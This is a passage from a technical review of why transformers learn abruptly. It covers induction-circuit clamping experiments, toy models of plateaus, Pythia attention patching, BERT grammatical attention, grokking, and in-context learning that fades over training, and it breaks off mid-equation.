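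To find out what holds up the drop in loss, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. They fixed part of the circuit's computation at the correct result from the first step of training and let the model learn the rest. Gopalani and Hu's restart with finished attention weights, in the moving-sum task, followed a similar idea. The results for the induction circuit were:

| Supplied from the start | Loss during training |
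|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Where the previous-token head attends | Plateau, then a similar drop |
| The previous-token head's whole output | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token output and copying | Closer to a smooth decline |
| Previous-token output and matching | Smooth decline |

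The plateau and sudden drop disappear only when the model has a single part left to learn. Singh and colleagues conclude from this that three parts interact: the previous-token head, the matching of query to key, and the copying of the label to the output. Earlier researchers had focused on the first two and often assumed that copying was easy.

A model learns copying smoothly when it has perfect matching throughout training. When the researchers instead substituted perfect matching into checkpoints from an ordinary run, the loss still dropped suddenly across the checkpoints. The missing parts of the circuit had also held back copying during that run. A component that appears suddenly in a series of checkpoints may therefore be easy to learn by itself.

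Clamping also showed why the timing of the drop changed. More classes of character delayed it by making matching harder to learn, and more labels delayed it by making copying slower to learn.

### Why the plateau is long and the drop short

Training changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that parameter would alter the loss. In this circuit, improving one part barely affects the loss while the other parts are missing. A previous-token head is useless if no later head uses its output, and the copying step can't select the right label until the matching step can locate it.

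Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which the output is a product of three vectors. Single numbers are enough to show the effect. Suppose that a, b and c stand for the quality of the three parts, and that each should equal 1:

loss = ½ × (1 − abc)²

speed at which a changes = bc × (1 − abc)

The speed depends on b times c, so if both are 0.1, then a learns at about a hundredth of the speed it would have if both were 1. Starting with all three at 0.1, the equations give:

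| Value of a, b and c | Loss | Speed of change | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 8.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 8.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 9.5 |

More than half of the time passes while the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.49. Most of the drop happens in the last 1.4 units of time, because each part's improvement speeds up the other two. If b and c were fixed at 1 from the start, a would go from 0.1 to 0.9 in 2.2 units, and the loss would fall fastest at the beginning.

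Halving the initial values to 0.05 roughly doubles the total time. If all three started at exactly zero, they would never change, because that point is a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient is zero even though the loss is lower in some directions.

The three-part picture also fits a mathematical analysis by Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They simplified a two-layer transformer and its task until they could prove that training moves the weights in only 19 independent directions, however large the model is. The weights moved substantially in only three of these. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the query attend to the right label, and the third outputs that label. When they allowed the weights to change only in these three directions, the loss curve looked almost the same. The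 proof assumes idealised random data and weights that start at zero, so it applies to real transformers only as an approximation.

### A task with one place to look

The toy product shows why there is a plateau but not how long it will last for a given dataset. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, derived a formula for this from an even simpler task. Each input is a sequence of T tokens, and each token is a list of d random numbers. Only the last token, x_T, matters, and the correct output is

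y* = W* x_T

where W* is a fixed table of numbers (a matrix) that the model has to learn. The model takes a weighted average of all the tokens and multiplies it by its own matrix W. It must therefore learn where to look and what to do with what it finds there.

Under mild assumptions, two quantities describe the whole course of training. One is w, which measures how far W has moved towards W*. The other is g, the gap between the attention score of the last token and that of the others. The share of attention on the last token is then

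s = 1 / (1 + (T − 1) × e^(−g))

Leaving out the noise from the irrelevant tokens, Zucchet and colleagues obtain these rates of change:

rate of change of w ≈ s × (√d − sw) / d

rate of change of g ≈ s × (1 − s) × w × (√d − sw) / d

Both w and g start at zero, so attention is uniform and s equals 1/T. In a sequence of 512 tokens, the last token, which is the one that matters, gets 0.2% of the attention. The first equation has s as a factor, so w grows very slowly. The second has both s and w as factors, so at the start attention doesn't improve at all. As w grows, attention begins to shift towards the last token. This makes w grow faster, which speeds up the shift, and eventually the loss drops sharply.

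The time it takes the loss to fall by a fraction ε is approximately

(T√d / 2) × ln(ε × T√d)

The plateau becomes slightly more than twice as long when the sequence length doubles or when d quadruples. Simulations of the simplified model matched this predicted scaling almost exactly.

Repetition in the data shortens the plateau in two ways. If the relevant token appears B times in the sequence, uniform attention already gives it B times the weight, and the factor T√d becomes T√d / B. The other kind of repetition is between sequences. Suppose that the relevant token is one particular favourite with probability p and random otherwise. The plateau is then proportional to

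T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 64, using the favourite token half the time cuts the plateau to about a quarter of its length. The model quickly learns what to do with this token, which makes attending to the right position useful, and that attention then helps with the other tokens. The advantage is temporary, since the less common tokens take longer to learn fully.

Zucchet and colleagues then trained standard two-layer transformers, in which attention depends on the content of the tokens. The plateau and drop remained, and longer sequences and larger d still delayed the drop, but the exponents changed, with plateau length growing as T^0.80 × d^1.29. The theory therefore correctly predicts the direction of each effect, but predicting when a drop will occur requires measuring the exponents first.

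They also tested a task that requires an induction head. The model sees a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and must recall that key's value. With twice as many pairs, the drop took almost five times as long to arrive. The researchers suspect that the effect is so strong because two attention patterns have to form together, one in each layer. Formation time also rises steeply in Muşat and colleagues' idealised model, where it grows with the square of the context length.

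In this task, repetition within a sequence made the drop happen up to four times sooner, and repetition between sequences made it happen up to twice as soon. But too much repetition encouraged shortcuts. If the query often appears several times in the list, a model can do well by choosing the most frequent value, but it then fails on lists without repeats.

### Signs of the same mechanism elsewhere

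If a skill in another model depends on parts that are useless on their own, the model's loss on the relevant tokens should fall sharply after a plateau, even if its average loss over all text barely changes.

The timing should also respond to the training data. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, confirmed this for language models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured when induction heads formed and fitted

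number of training steps ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is now the number of sequences per step and C is their length in tokens. Doubling the length brings induction heads forward by about a third, measured in steps. This appears to contradict Zucchet and colleagues, who found that longer sequences delay them. But in ordinary text, as Aoyama and colleagues point out, a longer sequence also supplies more tokens per step and more repeated pairs to learn from. In the recall task, it mainly adds distractors.

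Aoyama and colleagues then varied the repetition in artificial text. When a tenth of the tokens were repeats of earlier ones, induction heads formed if a repeated token was followed by the same token as before at least 30% of the time, but not if this happened only 10% or 20% of the time. The data can therefore determine whether the circuit forms, as well as when.

Researchers should also be able to find the circuit and interfere with it. Removing it along with the backup heads should destroy the skill. Supplying all but one of its parts from the start of training should eliminate the plateau, but this test is much more demanding, and few people could afford to run it on a large model.

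Zucchet and colleagues note that even simple networks without attention can show abrupt transitions. They also say it is unclear whether the jumps reported in large models come from longer training, greater capacity or both. Greater capacity seems to matter little for induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues found that model size had no significant effect on when these heads form, and every model with two or more layers that Olsson and colleagues examined had them by the end of training. A lack of induction heads is therefore unlikely to explain why GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter model failed at addition.

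## Whether the same circuits form suddenly in language models

Other abilities in language models may still depend on circuits that form as suddenly as induction heads do. A jump in a model's scores can't show whether this is so, because jumps have several possible causes. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that a performance curve alone can never establish emergence, and that researchers must also find a mechanism inside the model that explains the behaviour.

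This standard comes from physics. An engineer can predict how water will flow from a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and total mass, without tracking individual molecules. Krakauer and colleagues call a property emergent when the parts of a system organise themselves in a way that allows such a shorter description. For a language model, the description would be a small number of internal variables that let someone predict what the model does without knowing its individual weights.

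On this view, a sudden improvement need not be emergent. A half-written computer program may fail every test until the programmer adds the last loop, but Krakauer and colleagues say that its abrupt success would not count as emergence. The induction circuit's sudden improvement may not count either, since its parts are also of little use until they are all in place. However, a short matching rule predicts much of the circuit's behaviour, which supports calling it emergent under their standard.

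They are especially wary of language models because training adjusts every weight to fit an enormous body of human text. A model could learn a complicated ability from that text piece by piece, without forming a compact mechanism. Berti and colleagues base their own test for emergence on this standard. Even someone who rejects this use of the word "emergence" needs the evidence to compare a toy transformer with a language model.

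### Abilities that appear between two checkpoints

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a mechanism in the Pythia models. The study used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs of each size that differed only in their seed. Each run has 154 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart after step 512 and ending at step 143,000.

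Baherwani and colleagues mainly test copying. The prompt contains a string of tokens and then the same string without its last token, which the model has to supply. They count a run as having acquired the ability if, at the final checkpoint, the model assigns the highest probability to the correct token. They place the point of emergence, the earliest moment at which this is true, halfway between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it. They find this point by binary search, which assumes that a run never loses the ability after acquiring it, and they report checking that assumption.

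All ten runs learned to copy at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. At smaller sizes, only some runs did. Larger models learned earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between runs of the same size.

Testing whether the correct token is the most likely one imposes a threshold, which could by itself create a jump. Baherwani and colleagues therefore also plotted the probability of the correct token, a continuous metric. It stayed very low until the point of emergence and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

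Probability can exaggerate a jump too, because it is an S-shaped function of the raw scores that a model computes for each token. With two candidate tokens,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is the correct token's score minus the other's. Going from 5% to 95% requires z to rise by 5.9. If z climbed steadily from −10 to 10 over the whole of training, that rise would take about 42,000 steps and spread over dozens of checkpoints. A leap within 1,000 steps therefore means that something inside the model sped up. The checkpoints can't show how brief the change was, though. A thousand steps of Pythia training cover about 2 billion tokens, and a change that took the whole interval would look the same as one that took ten steps.

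To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that could copy with the one just before it. They gave the later checkpoint a prompt and recorded where each attention head attended. Then they gave the earlier checkpoint the same prompt, but forced one head to attend where it did in the later checkpoint. Everything else still came from the earlier checkpoint, including the information the head picked up from those positions. They did this for one head at a time and ranked the heads by how much the correct token gained.

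Forcing up to 16 of the top-ranked heads at once recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, but forcing any single head did not. Two of these heads had switched from nearly uniform attention to patterns typical of the induction circuit. One now attended to the previous token, and the other to the token that the model had to copy.

The same procedure gave similar results on three other tasks:

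| Task | What the model has to do | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| In-context repetition | Complete "atten" with "tion" after an earlier "attention" | Early, even in small models |
| Pattern completion | Continue a numbered list | Earlier in larger models |
| Indirect object identification | Name Mary, not John, as the person who receives something | In many runs never, even at about the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) |

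In the last task, one head already attended to a name before the ability appeared, but often to the wrong name. Afterwards, most of its attention had moved from "John" to "Mary".

### How much the patching shows

These experiments come closer than any benchmark curve to the standard that Krakauer and colleagues set, because they identify a change inside the model and show that it affects the output. But Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads by how much they helped on the same prompt they used as the test, which guaranteed some of the effect. The informative result is that attention patterns alone could close most of the gap.

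Sixteen heads are about 4% of the 384 heads in the 410-million-parameter Pythia, but a third of the 48 heads in the 70-million-parameter one. The ranking also left out heads that had shifted attention towards the first token of the prompt from every position. Many of these had ranked near the top before they were excluded, so the tidy patterns are only part of what changed.

Baherwani and colleagues conclude that learning where to attend is the bottleneck. Their patch shows what the model lacked at the last checkpoint before it succeeded, but something else may have held it back earlier. Copying developed slowly in Singh and colleagues' toy circuit, and the rest of Pythia's copying circuit might likewise have started working only a few thousand steps before the jump. Patching the finished attention patterns into much earlier checkpoints would show whether the rest of the circuit already worked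 long before then.

Each main result also comes from a single prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several copying prompts, the model learned them at different times within the same training run, so average performance over many prompts would rise less abruptly than performance on any one. They suspect that a model learns how to copy all at once but only gradually learns when to do it.

If so, different prompts should depend on many of the same heads. For the 410-million-parameter model, the researchers took the top 16 heads for each of two prompts and divided the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. This overlap averaged 0.23, compared with 0.05 for heads chosen at random, but in one run it was only 0.07. Only seven of the ten runs were compared, because the others could not do all the prompts. A shared copying circuit therefore seems likely, but it doesn't account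 for everything.

The largest model in these experiments has fewer than 1/400 as many parameters as GPT-3, and the tasks are simple. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether more complex abilities in larger models arise in the same way.

### The same bottleneck in an artificial task

Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so the researchers also built tasks that do. In one of them, the model reads 16 random bits and must output 16 more. Each output bit depends on three of the input bits, and it is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. In symbols,

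y = Ax mod 2

where x is the input and A is a 16-by-16 table of zeros and ones with three ones in each row. The table stays the same throughout training, and the model has to discover it.

There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, and a choice that includes only two of the three relevant bits predicts the answer no better than chance. This makes the right attention pattern hard to reach by gradual improvement.

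A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned the task in a series of sudden drops in loss separated by plateaus. Baherwani and colleagues measured the loss separately for each output bit and found that a drop corresponded to learning one row of the table. In the drop they examined most closely, two heads switched from almost uniform attention to focusing on the inputs that mattered for that row. Runs with different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times, much as Pythia runs learned to copy at different times.

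They then used a version of Gopalani and Hu's intervention. Throughout training, they added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions, which biased every head toward them. The plateaus disappeared, and the model learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. In a harder version of the task, with eight relevant inputs per output, a model without the bonus had made almost no progress after 10,000 steps, while a model with it finished learning in under 1,000.

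A different task shows that even a simple pattern can be hard to find in a long input. The model sees successive states of a row of coloured cells, in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The plateau grew with longer rows, and at 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. Zucchet and colleagues' theory also predicts longer plateaus for longer inputs. With the attention bonus, the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length. Adding colours or possible rules did not change the plateau unless it made the task unlearnable.

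The difficulty depends on the architecture as well as the task. MLP-Mixer, a network that combines positions using learned weights that don't depend on the input, learned the bit task about ten times faster than the transformer but did worse on the coloured cells. Adding heads to the transformer helped on both tasks, possibly because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. Adding layers helped with the coloured cells but not with the bits, where models with 8 or 12 layers failed altogether.

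The artificial tasks and the Pythia experiments support each other, but they test different things. In the artificial tasks, the researchers changed attention during training and the plateau vanished. In Pythia, they changed attention in an existing checkpoint without further training, so the experiment can't show whether Pythia would have learned to copy earlier, or without a jump, if it had attended to the right positions from the start. The right positions in the artificial tasks are also fixed in advance, whereas a model that copies from text has to find them from the content. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that content-dependent attention patterns may behave differently.

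Another of their experiments connects artificial data to language more directly. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on artificial sequences, either strings of brackets or the coloured-cell kind, before training it on ordinary text. In-context repetition tended to appear earlier than in models trained only on text, even after counting the extra training. The ability to continue a numbered list did not consistently appear earlier, and none of the models learned the copying task within 5,000 steps. The evidence is weak because there were only four seeds, but it suggests that something a transformer learns from artificial data can speed up a transition in text.

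### Symptoms of a plateau in larger models

Gopalani and Hu examined larger language models, up to 7 billion parameters, but they looked for the symptoms of the plateau seen in toy models, not its cause. One symptom is repetition. After about 50 training steps on the moving-sum task, roughly 80% of the toy model's outputs match the next output. The similarity of its internal representations also rises to about 0.95. Both symptoms fade as the model learns where to attend.

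In the toy model, attention controls the plateau and the repetition. When the researchers multiplied the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start, similarity peaked at only about 0.6 and training finished sooner. When they multiplied it by 0.2 or 0.5, the plateau and the repetition lasted longer. In the running-totals task, where neighbouring answers are never equal, the model still filled its answers with a few recurring numbers, and similarity reached 0.8, so the model doesn't simply learn the repetition from repetitive data.

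To check for these symptoms in language models, Gopalani and Hu gave 100 science questions to early checkpoints of Pythia and had them generate eight tokens for each. They tested four sizes between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers repeated a single token, such as a line break. The pattern in OLMo-2 was similar.

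A less interesting explanation is that a new language model can lower its loss quickly by learning which tokens are common, before it learns how they depend on context. Such a model would make nearly the same prediction everywhere, so its internal representations would be alike and its output repetitive, whether or not an attention circuit was slowly forming. Gopalani and Hu did not alter attention in the language models, so we can't tell from their results whether attention controls the symptoms there as it does in the toy model. The symptoms are also not tied to any particular ability.

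### Grammar in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) intervened in the training of BERT, a 12-layer transformer language model that learns by filling in hidden words in text from Wikipedia and books. In a trained BERT, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "The bird builds ugly nests", for example, one head might link "nests" to "builds" and another might link it to "ugly".

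Chen and colleagues measured how often these attention links agreed with a grammarian's analysis of the sentence. Agreement rose sharply at a consistent point in training, at the start of a steep fall in loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, then levelled off while the loss kept falling. During the second part of the fall, the model abruptly improved on BLiMP, a test in which it must prefer a grammatical sentence to a slightly altered ungrammatical one. The order was the same with all three seeds, and the transitions remained when the researchers used continuous metrics.

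To test whether the attention links caused the improvement, they added a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ penalises the model for attending to such words, and a negative λ rewards it. These are the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds:

| Grammatical attention | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
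| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither the internal jump nor the jump in grammar clearly occurred. The penalised model still scored 67% on a test where guessing gives 50%, so Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding that grammatical attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. They also say that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it needs. The penalty may also do harm simply because it discourages the model from attending to words that are often the most informative.

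The rewarded model was no better at grammar than the ordinary model and much worse at predicting words. Ordinary runs with more grammatical attention did not have better grammar either. So the experiment supports the narrower claim that the sudden improvement in grammar depends on an earlier sudden change in attention.

Penalising grammatical attention also brought forward a different drop in the loss, at around 6,000 steps. Chen and colleagues think the model has another strategy available, which normally competes with grammatical attention. This would explain why a brief penalty at the start slightly improved the loss, although the improvement was no longer significant after longer training.

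Krakauer and colleagues name this study as a candidate for real emergence in a language model, because the sudden fall in loss comes with a new internal structure that seems to allow a simpler description. They offer it as an example of emergence through scaling, but Chen and colleagues followed one size of model through its training, so their result doesn't explain why a large model can do something that a small one can't. The evidence for simplification is also mixed. By Chen and colleagues' measures, the model's complexity fell steeply just before the grammatical links appeared, rose until grammar improved, and then fell for the rest of training.

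### From in-context learning to emergent abilities

None of these experiments explains a jump that comes with scale, such as GPT-3's improvement at addition. The best argument for connecting the two kinds of change is based on in-context learning. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Lu and colleagues (2023), who tested four families of models (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which mostly requires memory, and one about the grammar of nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that the supposed emergent abilities depended on in-context learning.

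If that is right, a single mechanism might explain many emergent abilities. In-context learning is thought to begin when induction heads form, and they form suddenly in both toy transformers and language models. The jump in a two-layer transformer would then be a small-scale version of the event that gives large models their emergent abilities.

Some of the evidence for the premise comes from older models. Berti and colleagues doubt that Lu and colleagues' findings apply to later ones such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which do well on difficult mathematics and science questions. The premise doesn't always hold even for GPT-3, whose largest version solved about a third of three-digit additions with no examples in the prompt.

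A more serious problem is that induction heads form early in training and even in small models, including the two-layer transformers that Olsson and colleagues studied. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, by Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt, tracked them in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In every model, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and by the end of training they were similarly strong across model sizes. Their presence therefore cannot explain why only a large model can add.

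Induction heads could still matter if larger models made better use of them, so Yin and Steinhardt tested how much few-shot performance depends on them and on function-vector heads, which represent the task. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in prompts with ten examples, so that the examples no longer showed what the task was. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts with correct answers. If this made the model more likely to give the right answer, that head had been supplying information about the task.

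Induction heads and function-vector heads are easy to confuse. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that the heads with the largest effect in GPT-J, an open language model, attend mostly to the answers in the examples, which looks like induction. Some of these heads also continued repeated random sequences, the defining behavior of an induction head, but others did not. Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this overlap by removing induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads, and vice versa.

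Across 12 models, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy much more than removing induction heads did, and the difference grew with model size. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the 70-million-parameter model, so studying only that model would have led researchers to overestimate the importance of induction heads in larger ones.

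Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training, whereas induction heads rose sharply and then levelled off. Yin and Steinhardt used only eight checkpoints per model, so they could have missed short jumps, but a single sudden jump would not explain the steady rise over most of training. Few-shot accuracy started to improve when induction heads appeared and then kept improving slowly.

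Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, and no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler mechanism may help a model develop the more abstract one. If so, the early jump would contribute indirectly to abilities that appear much later. But some function-vector heads never showed much induction behaviour. Şahin and colleagues' models also learned most few-shot tasks about as well after training that suppressed copying as after training that did not.

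The strength of function-vector heads doesn't explain the effect of scale either. Their scores showed no clear trend with model size and were low in both the smallest Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

The connection to toy transformers is more plausible if it doesn't depend on induction heads in particular. Large models may need many attention patterns that are harder to learn than copying, and each could form suddenly after a long period of training. Indirect object identification is a modest example, since many small Pythia runs finished training without learning it.

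## When two solutions compete: grokking and in-context learning that fades

The networks described so far performed badly until the last missing part of a circuit was in place. A curve can also jump when a network already has one way of getting the right answers and a second way overtakes it. Researchers have studied two cases of this closely in toy models. In grokking, a network that has memorised its training examples later learns a general rule. In the other case, a transformer first learns to read answers from its context and later comes to rely on memory.

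### Perfect on old equations, lost on new ones

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 parameters to fill in the blanks of a table. One table gave the results of division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. The input represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 12 comes before 13. The researchers trained the network on half of the 9,312 possible equations and tested it on the rest.

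The network got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the unseen half barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only after nearly a million steps. Its loss on the unseen equations rose for most of that flat stretch, so by that measure it was getting worse. The graph's logarithmic time axis makes the later improvement look more sudden. On a linear axis, the flat stretch would take up only the first tenth of the run.

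Grokking is easy to confuse with abrupt learning, because both have a plateau followed by a rise. The difference lies in how the network does on its training data in the meantime:

| | Training data during the plateau | New data during the plateau | What improves at the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt learning | Poor | Poor | Both |
| Grokking | Nearly perfect | Poor | New data only |

Gopalani and Hu's moving-sum transformer could not have grokked, since it had no fixed set of examples to memorise.

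The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues measured this on a table of ways to rearrange five objects. When the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make that time five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training examples stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With plenty of data, the curves for training and unseen examples rose more or less together.

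### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 for 40,000 epochs (full passes through the training data), using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

The finished network adds numbers in the way a clock adds hours. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the hand has gone past 12. The network places the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle and turns them into angles, then combines the angles of a and b with standard trigonometric identities. It does this at five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Leaving out the weight it gives each frequency, the score of a possible answer c is

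score(c) = sum over the five k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Every cosine is 1 when c is correct, so the right answer scores 5. A single frequency would barely separate it from some wrong answers. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost one full turn. Over all five frequencies, the same wrong answer scores only about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the output from outside the circuit was slightly hurting performance.

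They then applied the same deletions to earlier checkpoints. The restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies and so measures how well the circuit would do by itself. The excluded loss removes them and measures how well the network does on its training sums without the circuit, which in practice means from memory. These two progress measures divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
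|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

For 8,000 epochs in the middle of training, the training and test curves barely change. During this time, the network gets more and more of its training answers from the circuit and fewer from memory. The test loss drops only once the circuit is in place and the network loses what it had memorised, presumably because the memorised parts had been interfering with its answers to new sums.

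### How much of the jump is in the measurement

Thresholded scoring cannot explain this jump, because the test loss is a continuous metric and it drops suddenly too, unlike the loss in Levi and colleagues' linear model. But the restricted loss, computed from the same outputs with the memorised part removed, shows the network improving long before the test loss moves.

The restricted loss bends at about the point where the test loss begins to drop, so it isn't perfectly smooth. Like the attention measure in the moving-sum task, it depends on knowing the solution, here the five frequencies, which the researchers found by analyzing the trained network. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), calls grokking the most complete demonstration of progress measures so far, and notes that researchers typically derive them from the completed mechanism. Progress measures therefore explain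 a jump better than they predict one. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the transition will come.

### Why the memorised solution loses

The training loss alone does not force a network to replace memorised answers that work. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, the change was driven by weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step and so favours solutions that need smaller weights. The circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does, so it gradually replaces memorisation.

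*Understanding AI from the Inside* credits Varma and colleagues with turning this into a theory that makes predictions. Memorising more examples takes more weight, while a general rule takes the same weight however many examples it covers. With too few examples, memorising should therefore take less weight than the rule. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would lose the rule if trained further on a small enough dataset ("ungrokking"), and that with a dataset of intermediate size a network would generalise late and only partly ("semi-grokking"). They confirmed both predictions in experiments.

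Grokking also depends on the size of the starting weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) plotted loss against the overall size of a network's weights. The training loss was L-shaped, staying low beyond a certain size, while the test loss was U-shaped, low only in the middle. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data at once, but it generalises only after the weights have shrunk towards the bottom of the U. Liu and colleagues used this finding to produce grokking on tasks with images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on the algorithmic tasks where it was first seen. This suggests that the delay is due more to how the network was set up and trained than to the nature of arithmetic.

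Weight decay can't fully explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, but the division network in the original experiment grokked without weight decay. The researchers left it out to show how late generalisation can begin.

When Nanda and colleagues trained the same network on the same task with enough sums, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, and both losses fell sharply together some way into the run. This suggests that grokking and abrupt learning can share a cause, the formation of a useful circuit, and that a small dataset adds a period in which memorised answers hide the circuit.

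### In-context learning that disappears

A model that could solve a task in context can also end up relying on memory instead. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained a 12-layer transformer on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters, followed by a ninth to label. Three of the eight always belonged to the same class as the ninth, so the model could find a match and copy its label. Each of the 1,600 classes also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead memorise which label went with which character.

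The researchers used two tests to distinguish these strategies. In one, they randomly relabeled the characters 0 or 1 for each sequence, so the model could infer the correct label only from the context. In the other, the sequence contained no matching character, so the model had to rely on memory.

In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded, while memory slowly improved. The training loss fell throughout. Earlier researchers had used identical settings but saw no fading because they stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

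Singh and colleagues varied the model and the data to see what affected the fading:

| Change | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect |
| Wider layers | Higher peak, slower fading |
| More classes, up to 12,800 | Higher peak, slower fading |
| More images per class, from 10 to 20 | Higher peak, faster fading |
| Some classes much commoner than others | Later peak and slower fading; with extreme imbalance, it never appeared |
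| Moderate penalty on large weights | No fading in the time tested |

In-context learning also faded when researchers replaced the images with token representations from the LLaMA models, though the task was still to match items with labels.

Singh and colleagues call this the opposite of grokking, because the model moves from a more general solution to a less general one. The last row of the table is consistent with grokking, though, because a penalty on large weights favours the general solution in both cases. The researchers also tried applying the penalty to only part of the model. This slowed the fading when the penalty covered the MLP layers, where other work suggests that transformers store memorised facts, but not when it covered only the attention layers.

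It is less clear why, without a penalty, memory should replace copying from the context, since copying can also solve the training task. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention never concentrates entirely on the matching character, so copying always leaves a little loss that memory can remove.

The fading was gradual. Competition between two solutions therefore does not have to produce a sudden change in either direction.

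### One layer shared, the other contested

A follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), examined the inside of the network during the changeover. It reproduced the fading in a two-layer, attention-only transformer that saw just two labelled characters before the one it had to label.

The strategy that replaced in-context learning relied only partly on memory. The network had memorized which label belonged to each character, but could use this only if the label appeared somewhere in the sequence. When the label was missing, the network did barely better than chance.

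To see which strategy the network was using, the researchers swapped the labels. With colours in place of characters, suppose that red always goes with 4 and blue with 9 during training. In the sequence "red 9 blue 4 red", copying from the context gives 9 and memory gives 4. The network copied from the context early in training and answered from memory by the end. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

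The second layer, which finds a label and copies it to the output, hardly changed in this period. When the researchers put the final version of that layer into earlier checkpoints, the network behaved almost as before. The change was in the first layer, whose heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one. Freezing the first layer at any checkpoint stopped the changeover at that point.

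Because the second layer served both strategies, each could help the other. One network was trained on data where labels changed from sequence to sequence, so that only in-context learning would work. It got stuck on a long plateau, but learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had ended up relying on memory. In-context learning therefore developed more easily when it was not the only solution available. But if the memory strategy had fully formed first, in-context learning never appeared.

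Singh and colleagues summarise this in a small model that extends the product of three parts from their earlier work on induction heads. With single numbers in place of the lists of numbers they used, it becomes

loss = [(1 − abc)² + μ] × (1 − dbc)² + α × a²d²

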